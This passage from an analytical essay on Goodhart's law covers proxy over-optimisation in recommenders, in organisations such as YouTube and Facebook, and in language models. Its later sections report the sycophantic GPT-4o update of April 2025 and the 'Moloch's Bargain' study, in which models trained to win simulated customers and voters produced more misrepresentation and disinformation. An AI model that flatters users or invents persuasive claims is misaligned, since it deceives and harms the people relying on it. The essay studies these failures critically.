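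Revenue is easy to measure, engagement quality and diversity are harder and more expensive, and well-being is extremely difficult. The designers use a proxy that is the sum of only revenue and engagement quality. Suppose the system starts with little revenue or engagement quality, and no attribute can fall below zero.

| Stage | Revenue and engagement quality (each) | Diversity and well-being (each) | Proxy | Overall value |
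|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Best point | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Later | 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| End | 7.07 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

At first, a small loss of diversity and well-being brings a large gain in revenue and engagement. Later, even small gains require large losses, but the algorithm continues because its score doesn't include those losses. From the point where overall value is highest to the end of the optimisation, the proxy rises by 41 per cent and overall value falls by 29 per cent.

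Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the optimisation converges, every attribute omitted from the proxy ends at its minimum. If diversity, for example, were still above its minimum, the algorithm could reduce it slightly and use the freed resources to raise revenue, so the optimisation would not have converged. This need not be disastrous, since the minimum might be acceptable.

A second theorem gives the conditions under which optimising any fixed proxy that omits an attribute will eventually push overall value below any given level, whichever algorithm is used. People must value every attribute, and every attribute must use some of the shared resource. Pushing the system far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or undesirable, and at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall low enough for the loss to occur.

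The theorem covers the eventual result but not how soon the losses begin. It also assumes that resources are scarce. A ranker that replaces films nobody wants with films that suit each viewer can raise both engagement and welfare, and a company may be able to keep making such improvements for years. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove that a suitably chosen proxy is safe if the algorithm holds the omitted attributes constant, though they acknowledge that this is hard when designers don't know everything that matters.

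Adding the final goal to the score may not be enough to make a system pursue it. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) constructs a case in which even a small reward for an intermediate goal makes the highest-scoring system keep collecting that reward instead of pursuing the final goal. Suppose a ranker earns 1 point for each minute it keeps a reader clicking and 20 points for a subscription, but a new subscriber then leaves for 50 minutes. Pursuing subscriptions earns less than 20/50 = 0.4 points a minute, so the ranker scores higher by keeping the reader clicking forever at 1 point a minute. Anyone who combines clicks and revenue in one score therefore has to consider how often a system can collect each reward, as well as the weights.

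### Optimising into a wall

In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) tested how often optimising a proxy first improves the true goal and then worsens it. They used reinforcement learning, which trains software to choose actions that earn it reward. They generated many small artificial environments, such as grids and branching trees, gave each a true reward and a series of proxy rewards, and optimised the proxies with increasing strength. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3 per cent of the experiments.

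Their explanation is geometric. Suppose a feed contains x units of informative posts and y units of exciting ones, with a limit of 2x + y ≤ 4. The true goal is x and the proxy is 0.6x + 0.8y. Starting from an empty feed, the quickest way to raise the proxy is to add 0.6 units of informative posts for every 0.8 units of exciting ones. The true goal also rises until the feed reaches the limit at x = 1.2 and y = 1.6. After that, the proxy can rise further only if exciting posts replace informative ones. Replacing all of them raises the proxy from 2.0 to 3.2 and lowers the true goal from 1.2 to 0.

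The smaller the angle between the directions in which the proxy and the true goal improve, the less likely this reversal is. If engineers know an upper limit on that angle, they can use a method from Karwowski and colleagues to calculate when to stop optimising so that the reversal cannot happen. In the researchers' experiments, the method always prevented the reversal, but it lost on average between 10 and 44 per cent of the reward, depending on the environment. It stops as soon as any possible true goal might suffer, even though the actual goal would often have kept improving.

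The 19.3 per cent figure comes from environments and rewards that Karwowski and colleagues chose, so it is not an estimate for real products. The theory also assumes a finite number of situations and actions and an environment that doesn't change, but a feed's users and publishers change in response to the ranker. Nobody knows the angle between clicks and welfare.

### Telling a weak proxy from an over-optimised one

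With a weak proxy, the goal improves, but by less than the proxy does, as with revenue in the best-of-100 example. With over-optimisation, the goal improves at first and then gets worse. A company with a weak proxy can keep optimising it and expect smaller gains, or look for a better measure, while a company that has over-optimised would do better to optimise less.

Comparing two versions of a product usually isn't enough to tell over-optimisation from a target that was bad all along. In the invented news app, ranker A had a CTR of 4 per cent and 24 reads per thousand items shown, and ranker B had 5 per cent and 20 reads. If clicks were merely a weak proxy, ranker B would have produced slightly more reads than ranker A. Suppose the company also tries a third ranker that gives less weight to clicks and has a CTR of 3 per cent. If it produces 20 reads, then reads rose from 20 to 24 and fell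 back to 20 as the CTR rose, which is over-optimisation. If it produces 26, reads fell each time the CTR rose, and clicks were a bad target from the start.

The most useful data would come from an experiment that varies the weight on clicks over several levels, including very low ones, and measures the goal at each. The experiment should run long enough for users to adjust. As a baseline, the company also needs the correlation between clicks and the goal across models not selected for their clicks.

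With that baseline, the company can check whether the relationship holds after selection. If the proxy's correlation with revenue is 0.6, winners of 100-candidate contests should average 1.5 standard deviations above the mean on revenue. An average close to 1.5 means that the proxy is no weaker than before. An average of 0.5 means that selection has weakened the link, although choosing by the proxy still raises revenue. A single winner is weak evidence, because even in the normal example its revenue would typically differ from 1.5 by about 0.8. With 16 such contests, the standard error of the average falls to about 0.2.

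Other data can help identify the mechanism. Retesting a winner on new users shows how much of its lead in clicks was luck. Randomly adding a "breaking" label to some stories shows whether the extra clicks bring subscriptions. Comparing headlines before and after a launch, ideally across markets that got the ranker at different times, can show whether publishers have adapted to it.

Few published experiments test enough settings to find a turning point. In the app-store and LinkedIn experiments, heavier ad loads still earned more than the usual ones after two to three months. Google reported that cutting its mobile ad load was good for business, which suggests the company had been showing too many ads, but outsiders can't check this without revenue figures. Milli and colleagues compared only two settings on Twitter, so their study can't show whether users would have preferred a ranker that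 gave engagement half as much weight.

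## How can a whole organisation over-optimise a proxy?

The app-store, LinkedIn and Twitter experiments each compared a few settings of one system. A large company makes hundreds of changes a year to many systems, and its staff decide which models to build, which results count as success and which changes to keep. Those decisions can optimise a proxy much further than any one model does.

### From a goal to a launch

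In a 2018 column for Columbia University, Chris Wiggins, the chief data scientist of *The New York Times*, describes how a company turns its goals into metrics. The company wants revenue or profit. Its product managers turn that into a product goal, such as more monthly active users, and then into key performance indicators (KPIs), such as time spent in the app or the probability of a click. Each team then gets a target for its KPI, tests many changes and launches the ones that raise the KPI.

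Careers depend on the same numbers. *Pay For Performance and Beyond*, Holmström's Nobel lecture in economics (2016), argues that KPIs can have a surprisingly strong effect on employees even when bonuses are modest, because they show what management wants and people like to impress their superiors. When asking for promotion, an engineer can cite a 0.3 per cent rise in viewing time but has no figure for leaving viewers slightly better informed.

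This process resembles training a model. A training algorithm repeatedly adjusts a model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to improve the model's score. The company does much the same to its product by keeping the changes that raise the KPI. Every model involved can be well built, and the engineers may have no say in the target. *YouTube executives ignored warnings, letting toxic videos run rampant*, a 2019 Bloomberg report published in the Daily Herald, quotes Paul Covington, who helped design YouTube's recommender. When someone at a conference asked how engineers decide what to aim for, he replied, "Product tells us that we want to increase this metric", referring to a separate division of the company.

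Small gains add up. Shortform's *Marketing OKR Examples*, which summarises a book by the investor John Doerr, reports that YouTube made 150 changes in 2016 that each affected viewing time by 0.2 per cent. If every change increased viewing time and the gains compounded, the total rise was about 35 per cent (1.002¹⁵⁰ ≈ 1.35).

Small losses add up too, but they are easier to miss. Suppose each of the 150 changes also lowered some outcome that nobody was tracking by 0.05 per cent. The total loss would be about 7 per cent, but an A/B test of any one change would almost certainly fail to detect so small an effect. A long-term holdout could reveal the total, but only if somebody thought to measure that outcome.

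The kinds of changes teams propose can also shift over time. In an invented example, a video service launches 200 changes a year, and each raises viewing time by 0.1 points on an index. Changes that help viewers find what they want also raise the value viewers get by 0.1 points, while changes that only make it harder to stop watching lower that value by 0.1 points.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
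| Launches that help viewers find what they want | 150 | 50 |
| Launches that make it harder to stop | 50 | 150 |
| Gain in viewing time | 20 | 20 |
| Change in value to viewers | +10 | −10 |

The mix of launched changes shifts because teams use up the helpful ideas first and then copy whatever launched successfully. The service's dashboard shows the same gain in both years. Changes that would have helped viewers but reduced viewing time never launch. The harm in the second year can happen without anyone wanting it or knowing about it.

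### Why people neglect what nobody measures

Management scholars described how staff over-optimise a proxy long before recommender systems existed. Kerr (1995), in *On the folly of rewarding A, while hoping for B*, an update of his 1975 article, describes an American insurance company that wanted its staff to pay surgical claims accurately and measured accuracy by counting returned cheques and letters of complaint. Customers complained when the company paid too little but seldom when it paid too much, so new employees soon learned an informal rule: "When in doubt, pay it out!" The company counted the complaints correctly, but the count missed most overpayments.

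Kerr blames such failures partly on managers' fondness for simple numbers and easily seen behaviour. He also thinks concern for fairness or morality sometimes takes priority over efficiency. Finally, he blames hypocrisy, because some people who hand out rewards may be getting what they want, whatever they claim to hope for.

Boettger and Greer (1994) reply in *On the Wisdom of Rewarding A While Hoping for B* that organisations often have to serve two contradictory goals at once, so a reward system that looks inconsistent may be sensible. A platform might reward its engineers for growth and rely on professional pride, rules and a separate review team to protect quality. That can work if the reviewers have the power to block a launch.

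Kerr's article consists mostly of examples. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmström and Milgrom, 1991) gives a mathematical theory of an employee with several tasks, only some of which the employer can measure well. Its main example is a teacher who earns a bonus for pupils' test scores and so may neglect their curiosity and creative thinking, which the tests don't cover.

In an invented example, an engineer at a video service on a fixed salary would happily spend 4 hours a week on raising viewing time, which the company measures, and 4 hours on checking the quality of recommended videos, which it doesn't. An hour on viewing time is worth $10 to the company, and an hour on quality is worth $30. Every $3 of bonus per hour on viewing time leads the engineer to spend 4 more hours a week on it, but the extra work is tiring, so each added hour takes half an hour away from quality checks.

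| Bonus per hour on viewing time | $0 | $3 | $6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hours on viewing time | 4 | 8 | 12 |
| Hours on quality | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Value of the work to the company | $160 | $140 | $120 |
| Bonus paid | $0 | $24 | $72 |

With the $6 bonus, the engineer works 50 per cent longer and does three times as much of the measured task, yet the work is worth a quarter less. If the company can measure the first task perfectly, Holmström and Milgrom's formula for the best bonus reduces to

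bonus = p₁ − s × p₂,

where p₁ and p₂ are the values of an hour on the measured and unmeasured tasks, and s is the number of unmeasured hours that each extra measured hour displaces. Here it gives 10 − 0.5 × 30 = −$5, so the company should pay no bonus, and in theory should even charge the engineer for raising viewing time. If quality checks were worth only $10 an hour, the best bonus would be $5. The size of the bonus therefore depends on a task it doesn't mention.

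An employer can encourage a task it can't measure by paying less for the one it can measure. Holmström and Milgrom prove that a fixed wage is best in an extreme case, where the unmeasured task is essential and the employee can move attention freely between the two. They use this to explain why home renovation contracts seldom include a reward for finishing on time, although delays are common and easy to observe. A builder in a hurry may skimp on careful work that the homeowner can't easily check.

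An incentive can do damage even when the measure stays accurate. An Education Next article on Holmström's work gives the hypothetical example of every school spending three weeks preparing pupils for a test. The scores still show which pupils and schools have achieved more, because everyone had the same preparation, but all the pupils have lost three weeks of useful lessons. The same could happen at a news site where every writer spends a day a week polishing headlines. The most-clicked articles might still be the best ones, so checking whether clicks correlate with quality would not reveal that readers were getting fewer good articles.

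Employees may also raise the measure without doing any useful work, even when no machine-learning model is involved. Wells Fargo, an American bank, pressed its branch managers to sell more products to existing customers, measured their performance daily and tied their pay to sales targets. As the targets tightened, some managers opened accounts without the customers' knowledge. Holmström reports that these accounts brought the bank about $2.6 million in profit. By the end of 2016 they had cost it $185 million in penalties, and because of them it had lost thousands of employees, its chief executive and much of its reputation.

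Holmström and Milgrom suggest that a firm can sometimes avoid the problem by giving the measurable tasks to one person and the rest to another. A platform can likewise set up separate teams for growth and safety. But this works less well when one team's work undoes the other's. For example, a growth team that changes a ranker also changes the quality of what people see.

### YouTube's billion hours

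YouTube used to suggest videos that would get the most views. In 2012, it explained that this had rewarded videos that attracted clicks, such as those with "cleavage thumbnails", over videos that people went on to watch. It therefore began to favour videos that increased the time viewers spent watching that video and the ones that followed. YouTube later announced that it was extending the change to search results.

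The new metric, watch time, fixed a fault in counting clicks. In the invented news app, ranker B won on clicks by showing articles that readers abandoned, and it would have lost on a metric like watch time. YouTube reported less clicking and more watching as soon as it made the change. It also warned creators that artificially shortening their videos would not help them, because YouTube counted a video's contribution to the whole viewing session.

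YouTube took more watching as a sign that viewers were happier, and expected it to bring in more revenue too. Goodrow (2017), in *You know what's cool?*, says the company thought watch time was a better measure than views of whether a person had enjoyed a video. That is probably true, since people seldom sit through an hour of something they dislike. But people may also keep watching because they can't stop, as in the two-selves model, and watch time doesn't measure whether a video is true or what the viewer does afterwards.

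In autumn 2012, YouTube's leaders set a target of a billion hours of viewing a day by the end of 2016. According to Efrati's *YouTube Revenue Lags Forecasts as Competition Mounts*, this was a tenfold increase and would equal about a fifth of the time people spent watching television. The company rewrote its recommendation engine to pursue the target. Susan Wojcicki, who became chief executive in 2014, later said that such a clear objective gave the technical staff "a North Star". YouTube reached the target in October 2016.

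Bloomberg's reporters spoke to more than twenty current and recent employees for the Daily Herald report, and several described concerns that management had set aside. Yonatan Zunger, a privacy engineer at Google, YouTube's owner, proposed that YouTube stop recommending videos that nearly broke its rules but leave them on the site. The head of policy turned him down in or before 2016, and YouTube adopted a version of his idea in January 2019. A former senior manager said staff had been "so in the weeds trying to hit our goals" that they may not have looked beyond them.

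The reporters also describe a plan to pay creators according to engagement instead of the advertisements on their videos. YouTube's engineers worked on it for at least a year. In October 2017 Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, rejected it, partly because he feared it would feed people more of what they already believed, according to two people familiar with the discussion. Another source said the scheme was too complicated. If Pichai did reject it for the first reason, a senior executive saw a harm that watch time didn't measure and was able to act on it.

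YouTube denied that it put engagement above everything else. A spokeswoman said extreme content generally does not perform well on the platform. She also said the company had spent two years working on its content problems, made more than 30 policy changes in 2018 and used viewers' survey answers in its recommendations.

The report is good evidence about how YouTube made decisions, though most of its sources were anonymous and some had left the company unhappy. It is much weaker evidence that the watch-time target caused the spread of conspiracy videos. No published experiment compares YouTube with a version that kept views as its target, and that version might have rewarded sensational videos even more.

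Some of the harmful material may have increased watch time only briefly, because YouTube's demotion of tabloid-style videos reduced watch time at first but eventually increased it. A team that judged launches after three weeks would have rejected that change. In that case, the short test was at fault as well as the metric.

By 2019 YouTube was replacing the metric. *YouTube Now Tracks 'Quality Watch Time'* (Bergen and Shaw, 2019) reports that the company changed its recommender in 2016 to account for satisfaction, measured by surveys, shares, likes and dislikes. It then introduced two internal measures. One covered all time on the site, including on comments, and the other was "quality watch time", which the company had not finished defining. The choice mattered because YouTube used such metrics to guide how it paid staff and creators, ran advertisements and ordered search results.

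Satisfaction is also an imperfect proxy. Becca Lewis, a Stanford researcher, told Bergen and Shaw about a channel that critics accuse of promoting white supremacy, whose recent videos had over 30 times as many likes as dislikes. Its audience was evidently satisfied. Surveys can show whether viewers enjoyed a video, but not how it affects people who never watched it. Hostile groups can also organise to dislike a video, as viewers did with YouTube's own review of 2018.

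### Facebook's points for conversation

Facebook tried to choose a metric that was better for its users. In January 2018 its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, announced that the news feed would encourage "meaningful social interactions", especially between friends and family, which he said were better for people than passive scrolling. He expected people to spend less time on the site as a result. In September 2021 *The Wall Street Journal* reported, based on internal documents, that the company had also been worried about a decline in comments and other activity during 2017.

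The newspaper described a points system in which a like was worth 1 point, an emoji reaction or a reshare without text 5, and a substantial comment 30, with adjustments for how the people involved were connected. Before those adjustments, four substantial comments earned 120 points, more than 100 likes did. The formula gave comments the same points whether the people writing them were catching up or arguing.

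Facebook's researchers concluded that publishers and political parties were shifting their posts towards outrage to suit the new ranking. One Polish party's social media team estimated that the change had caused its posts to go from 50 per cent negative to 80 per cent negative. The team was describing its own behaviour, but its figures are estimates and the party had a reason to blame the algorithm. The ranking also changed for everyone, so there are no similar parties still under the old version to compare with.

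Staff proposed several remedies, including removing a boost for posts that the model expected to spread through long chains of reshares. Facebook did this for civic and health content in 2020. According to an internal memo, Zuckerberg was unwilling to apply the change more widely if it would materially reduce meaningful social interactions, so a fix for the metric's problems was judged by the metric itself. *The Washington Post* reported in 2021 that Facebook had also cut the weight of the angry emoji to zero in September 2020.

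Lars Backstrom, a Facebook vice-president, told the *Journal* that people will find ways to exploit any optimisation and that the company had a team to deal with this. Facebook also said that partisan divisions had been growing long before it existed. The experiment that removed reshared posts for three months gives that reply some support, since it found no detectable effect on polarisation. However, it changed the feeds of individual users and not the incentives of parties and publishers.

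### Could a society get only what it can measure?

In *What failure looks like* (2019), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano extends the argument from companies to society. He starts from the fact that trial and error works well for goals that people can measure quickly. Someone who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many messages and keep the ones that work. Helping Bob work out whether Alice would bring about the kind of society he wants is much harder. No quick result shows which advice was good, so the person helping him has to understand why the advice should help.

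Machine learning makes trial and error far more powerful, so Christiano expects it to widen the gap between what people can measure and what they want. Companies would get better at making profits, eventually by manipulating customers and regulators. Police forces would reduce complaints and make people feel safer, eventually by hiding their failures. Legislators would get better at seeming to solve problems. Optimising each proxy would bring real benefits at first, as optimising watch time did.

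Christiano accepts that people would notice many of these failures and respond with better proxies and new restrictions. But he thinks that as the systems grow more complex, repairing them will become too hard for unaided human reasoning and will itself require trial and error, guided by another easily measured goal. Facebook's memo is a small example, if the report of it is right, because the company judged a repair by its effect on the metric that needed repairing. Christiano thinks there may never be a moment when everyone agrees that things have gone wrong, partly because people really would be getting richer for a while.

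Carl Shulman, commenting on the essay, doubts that this halfway state would last. He argues that people with AI systems fairly well aligned with their wishes would use them to build better ones and would largely reverse problems such as Facebook's manipulation of users for clicks. If people had lost the power to reverse such problems, he argues, they would go on to lose nearly all control. Christiano's median expectation is that people will solve the underlying problem well enough to avoid catastrophe.

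They disagree about whether people can correct a proxy faster than others can exploit it. The evidence from platforms is mixed. YouTube replaced views with watch time and then began to replace watch time, but it took more than two years to adopt a proposal as simple as Zunger's. Platform companies also have a chief executive who can order a change, which a society lacks. A society does have courts, elections and a press, and press coverage prompted several of YouTube's fixes.

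### Proxy errors and costs to other people

An organisation that pursues a KPI fails in some of the same ways as a model that over-optimises its score. Both select from many candidates, so both tend to pick changes that exploit errors in the measure. Both neglect goals that the score omits because resources such as attention and staff time are limited, as in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem. Other people also adapt to both, as Polish parties and YouTube's creators did. All four mechanisms behind Goodhart's law can therefore operate without a badly trained model.

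Organisations optimise more slowly than training algorithms do. Training can adjust a model's parameters millions of times in a day, while a company launches hundreds or thousands of changes in a year. The slower pace gives people time to notice problems. Staff can object, journalists can investigate and managers can choose another metric, whereas a training algorithm keeps optimising the score it was given. But people who object still need to persuade managers whose own success may depend on the metric, usually without an equally precise number to support their case.

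The comparison also fails when the company gets what it wants. Economists call a cost that falls on people outside a transaction an externality, and measuring the company's own goal better doesn't remove it. The following figures, in millions of dollars, show the difference for two changes to an invented video service.

| Change | Profit predicted from early engagement | Actual lasting profit | Effect on people outside the company |
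|---|---|---|---|
| Constant notifications | +2 | −1 | 0 |
| More medical rumours | +2 | +2 | −5 |

The notifications are a proxy error, because the company misjudged its own profit by relying on early engagement. A perfect forecast would have stopped the launch. With the rumours, which are an externality, the prediction was right. A perfect forecast of profit would only make the company more confident about launching them, even though the total effect is a loss of $3 million.

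One can tell the two apart by asking what the company would do if it could predict its long-term profit exactly. Bing's bug and YouTube's tabloid videos look like proxy errors, because each company stood to lose in the end. The students who would pay for everyone to leave TikTok are closer to an externality, since each person's use makes staying away harder for others. Wells Fargo's false accounts were both, because they harmed customers and also cost the bank far more than they earned it.

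Outsiders often can't tell which kind they are looking at, because Kerr's hypocrisy is hard to prove and a company has reason to describe a profitable harm as an honest mistake in measurement. Wiggins's column quotes a leaked 2016 memo in which Andrew Bosworth, a Facebook vice-president, called anything that connects more people more often "de facto good". Wiggins takes this to mean that the metric had become an end in itself. A company that really held that view would not be making a proxy error by its own standards, whatever happened to its users. Bosworth later said he had not agreed with the memo even when he wrote it.

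Proxy errors and externalities also need different remedies. A company can reduce proxy errors on its own through longer tests, better surrogates and weaker bonus incentives, and it has a financial reason to do so. An externality usually persists until somebody makes the company bear the cost. Advertisers began to do this to YouTube in March 2017, when they boycotted the site over the videos their ads appeared on. That November, after widespread press coverage of disturbing videos aimed at children, YouTube removed ads from thousands of channels or took the channels down.

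## Do language models trained on approval or sales show the same divergence?

Developers can also train chatbots on quick user feedback. ChatGPT users can give each answer a thumbs-up or a thumbs-down. In April 2025, OpenAI added a reward based on these reactions when it trained an update to GPT-4o, the language model behind ChatGPT. It withdrew the update within days because the model had become sycophantic, flattering users and agreeing with them too readily.

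### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company updates a model. Engineers first train it on examples of good answers, then use reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers to a prompt, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Some signals measure correctness or safety, and others measure whether users like the answer. As in a feed's ranking formula, the result depends on each signal's weight.

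A modest change in the weight given to user approval can change which answer scores higher overall. In an invented example, an honest answer scores 8 on the main reward and 5 on approval, while a flattering answer scores 6 and 9. If approval has a weight of 20 per cent and the main reward has the rest, the honest answer scores higher, by 7.4 to 6.6. At 40 per cent, the flattering answer scores higher, by 7.2 to 6.8, even though the main reward still has more weight.

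OpenAI's update combined changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data, each of which had looked beneficial alone. The company's "early assessment" was that together they had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. This would be an interaction effect, like the one between the invented notification and headline models. OpenAI published no test that removed the changes one at a time, so outsiders can't tell how much of the sycophancy came from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

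OpenAI's usual checks did not stop the launch. Offline tests generally looked good, and the small group of users in an A/B test seemed to like the new model. Some of the expert testers who chat with each model before launch said its behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI's published guidelines for its models already discouraged sycophancy, but none of its launch tests measured it. The company launched the model because of the favourable test results, despite the testers' concerns, and later called this the wrong decision.

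The update reached all users on Friday 25 April. By Sunday the problem was clear, and that night OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about a day. In a shorter post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and promised to weight long-term satisfaction heavily.

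OpenAI also promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour, such as deception, invented facts or an unsuitable personality, as reasons to block a launch even when A/B tests look good. It said it would add tests for sycophancy and give hands-on testing more weight in launch decisions. Organisations tend to keep whatever raises the metric, and these rules give staff a way to object without needing another metric that shows harm.

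### Users came back more often

Later reporting suggests that the update did better on return visits as well as approval. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former employees for *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a *New York Times* investigation. Four said that users in the A/B test preferred the updated version's answers and were more likely to return each day. By then, the company treated how often users returned daily or weekly as an important measure.

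Return visits would eventually have exposed Bing's bug, but at OpenAI, testers returned more often to the more sycophantic model. They may have returned because they benefited from it, but in the two-selves model people also keep returning while the value of each visit falls.

Hill and Valentino-DeVries's account differs from OpenAI's on how clear the warning was. OpenAI said its hands-on testing had not explicitly flagged sycophancy, but three employees told the reporters that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up an internal chat channel to discuss it. The reporters are also more definite than OpenAI about the cause, saying that the company had given too much weight in training to exchanges that users liked.

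The earlier version that OpenAI restored, released in late March, was also sycophantic, but OpenAI kept it for its gains in maths, science and coding. The *Times* found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, including nine who went to hospital and three who died. These cases don't establish how many crises the chatbot caused, because some of its hundreds of millions of users would have become ill anyway.

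There is little evidence on whether OpenAI kept to the new launch rules. In August 2025 it released GPT-5, which was less validating and pushed back against delusional thinking. A team that included psychiatrists at Stanford found it better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems, but some users complained that it was colder. In October the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users, and declared a "Code Orange". His goals included raising the number of daily users by 5 per cent by the end of the year. OpenAI was therefore under strong pressure to increase use while the rules were in place, and the investigation mentions no later launch that it blocked because testers were uneasy.

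### Training models to win customers

A company could also train a model directly on sales. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, tried this with two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. In the sales task, a model read an Amazon description of an electronic product and wrote competing pitches for it. GPT-4o mini then played 20 different customers, each of whom commented on two pitches and chose one. An election task used candidates' biographies and simulated voters, and a social-media task used news articles and simulated readers.

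El and Zou compared two training methods. Rejection fine-tuning trains the model to write more like whichever of two pitches most customers preferred. Text feedback does the same and also trains the model to predict the customers' comments. Each task used 1,024 products, candidates or articles for training and a different 1,024 for testing. El and Zou instructed the models to stay truthful and used GPT-4o to judge whether their messages contained misrepresentation, disinformation or other harmful content.

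The paper's most striking claim is that a 7.5 per cent rise in engagement on social media came with 188.6 per cent more disinformation. Readers preferred the trained Qwen's posts to the untrained Qwen's in 57.5 per cent of contests, and the engagement figure is the 7.5 percentage points above an even split. Disinformation rose from 1.66 to 4.79 per cent of posts. The table gives the share of messages that the judge flagged before training and after training with text feedback.

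| Behaviour | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation in sales pitches | 0.91% | 1.27% | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Disinformation in campaign messages | 5.70% | 7.23% | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| Populist rhetoric in campaign messages | 26.69% | 29.87% | 23.02% | 24.97% |
| Disinformation in social-media posts | 1.66% | 4.79% | 7.78% | 5.53% |
| Unsafe encouragement in social-media posts | 1.60% | 1.86% | 0.98% | 1.37% |

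Llama became more popular with simulated readers, winning 52.4 per cent of contests, while its rate of disinformation fell by more than a quarter. So even in this experiment, optimising for an audience didn't always make a model less truthful.

The other headline figures combine results from different models or training methods. For sales, the abstract pairs Llama's 6.3-point gain from rejection fine-tuning with a 14.0 per cent rise in misrepresentation from text feedback. Rejection fine-tuning raised Llama's misrepresentation by only 5.7 per cent. For elections, the abstract pairs Llama's gain in votes with Qwen's rises in disinformation and populism.

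Many of the rises are also small in absolute terms. Llama's 14 per cent increase in misrepresentation is a rise from about 23 pitches in 1,024 to about 27. If the messages are treated as independent samples, Qwen's rise in social-media disinformation is roughly four standard errors, which is unlikely to be chance, and every other rise in the table is less than two. Nine of the ten rates went up, which is better evidence for a general pattern than the size of the individual rises.

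That pattern was weaker when El and Zou repeated the experiment with simulated people defined by traits such as age, education and income instead of by biographies. Misrepresentation and populism rose again, by an average of 18 and 19 per cent respectively. Election disinformation did not change on average, and unsafe encouragement fell slightly.

Real people also found the trained model's pitches more persuasive, at least for Llama on this sales task. El and Zou showed participants pairs of Llama's pitches, one written before training and one after, and asked which would make them more likely to buy. Participants chose the trained model's pitch in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56.2 per cent, close to the 55.9 per cent among simulated customers.

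But misrepresentation can explain very little of the six-point gain in Llama's win rate. The share of flagged pitches rose by about a third of a percentage point, so even if every additional flagged pitch had turned a loss into a win, the win rate would have risen by only that much. Training must have made the pitches more persuasive mainly in ways that the judge didn't flag. If the judge is reliable, a seller could discard the flagged pitches and keep nearly all of the benefit.

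The reliability of the judge, GPT-4o, is uncertain. It agreed with human annotators on 18 of 20 messages for four of the behaviours and on 16 of 20 for unsafe encouragement. Twenty messages are too few to detect a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent, but because the judge flags only 1 to 5 per cent of messages, that rate would make about a fifth or more of the flags false. The flagged messages also vary in seriousness. One example of disinformation was a post that put the deaths from a bombing at 80, when the article had reported at least 78.

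The experiment measures which of two texts the simulated customers and human participants chose. This is much closer to a click than to lasting revenue, because none of them faced the consequences of a purchase. In one pitch, the trained model claimed that a watch case was silicone, which the product description did not mention. A real buyer could return the case or leave a bad review, and the seller might then find that the invented detail cost more than it earned. El and Zou acknowledge that real users may penalise fabrication in ways that simulated ones can't.

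### What agreeable chatbots do to people

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested 11 ordinary language models and found that they affirmed users' actions 49 per cent more often than humans did. They also tested the models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they behaved badly. The forum had decided that all 2,000 writers had, but the models on average sided with the writer in 51 per cent of cases.

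To find out how this affects people, the researchers asked 800 Americans to recall a real conflict and discuss it with a chatbot over eight rounds. One version of GPT-4o was instructed to treat the user's actions as reasonable and morally acceptable, and the other to treat them as unreasonable and morally unacceptable, according to an earlier version of the paper (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025).

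People who talked to the agreeing version rated themselves 1.04 points more in the right on a seven-point scale. They were 0.49 points less willing to repair the relationship, for instance by apologising. They also rated that version's answers 9 per cent higher in quality and were 13 per cent more inclined to use it again. In two further experiments, 1,605 people imagined themselves in a dilemma adapted from the Reddit forum and read a single reply. The effects on judgement and on willingness to make amends were larger in these experiments.

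Whether people preferred the chatbot that served them worse depends on who was right in the quarrel. In the written dilemmas, Reddit users had judged the person to be in the wrong, so agreement was probably bad advice. In the live conversations, no outsider had judged the quarrel, and some participants may have been owed an apology. The researchers measured intentions rather than actions, so we can't tell from the experiment how many apologies the agreeing chatbot prevented.

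A bigger difficulty is that Cheng and colleagues compared a flattering chatbot only with a critical one. They included no neutral version because people often took neutral answers as agreement. The flattering chatbot could have made people surer of themselves, the critical one could have made them less sure, or both could have contributed to the one-point gap.

*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) did include a neutral chatbot, which presented several perspectives without taking sides. In an experiment with 1,099 people, a single conversation with a sycophantic chatbot did not make them blame the other person more, or consider that person's perspective less, than a conversation with the neutral one. These outcomes differ from willingness to apologise, so the result doesn't contradict the earlier study, but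 it does suggest that some of the earlier gap came from the chatbot that disapproved.

Ibrahim and colleagues ran a longer study, in which 1,364 Americans spent three weeks either discussing personal matters every other day with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or using no chatbot. People with the sycophantic chatbot were less satisfied with their real social interactions afterwards than people with the neutral one (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale), though they spent about as much time with others. They also became nearly as inclined to take personal problems to the chatbot as to friends and family. These effects are small, but many people use chatbots for far longer than three weeks.

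The strongest contrary result comes from *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026). In the experiment, 1,510 Americans each did ten tasks from a set of 30, such as dividing money with a stranger, choosing investments or estimating a tax bill. Participants first said which way they were leaning. They then made some decisions alone and others after talking for a few minutes to either an ordinary chatbot or a more sycophantic one.

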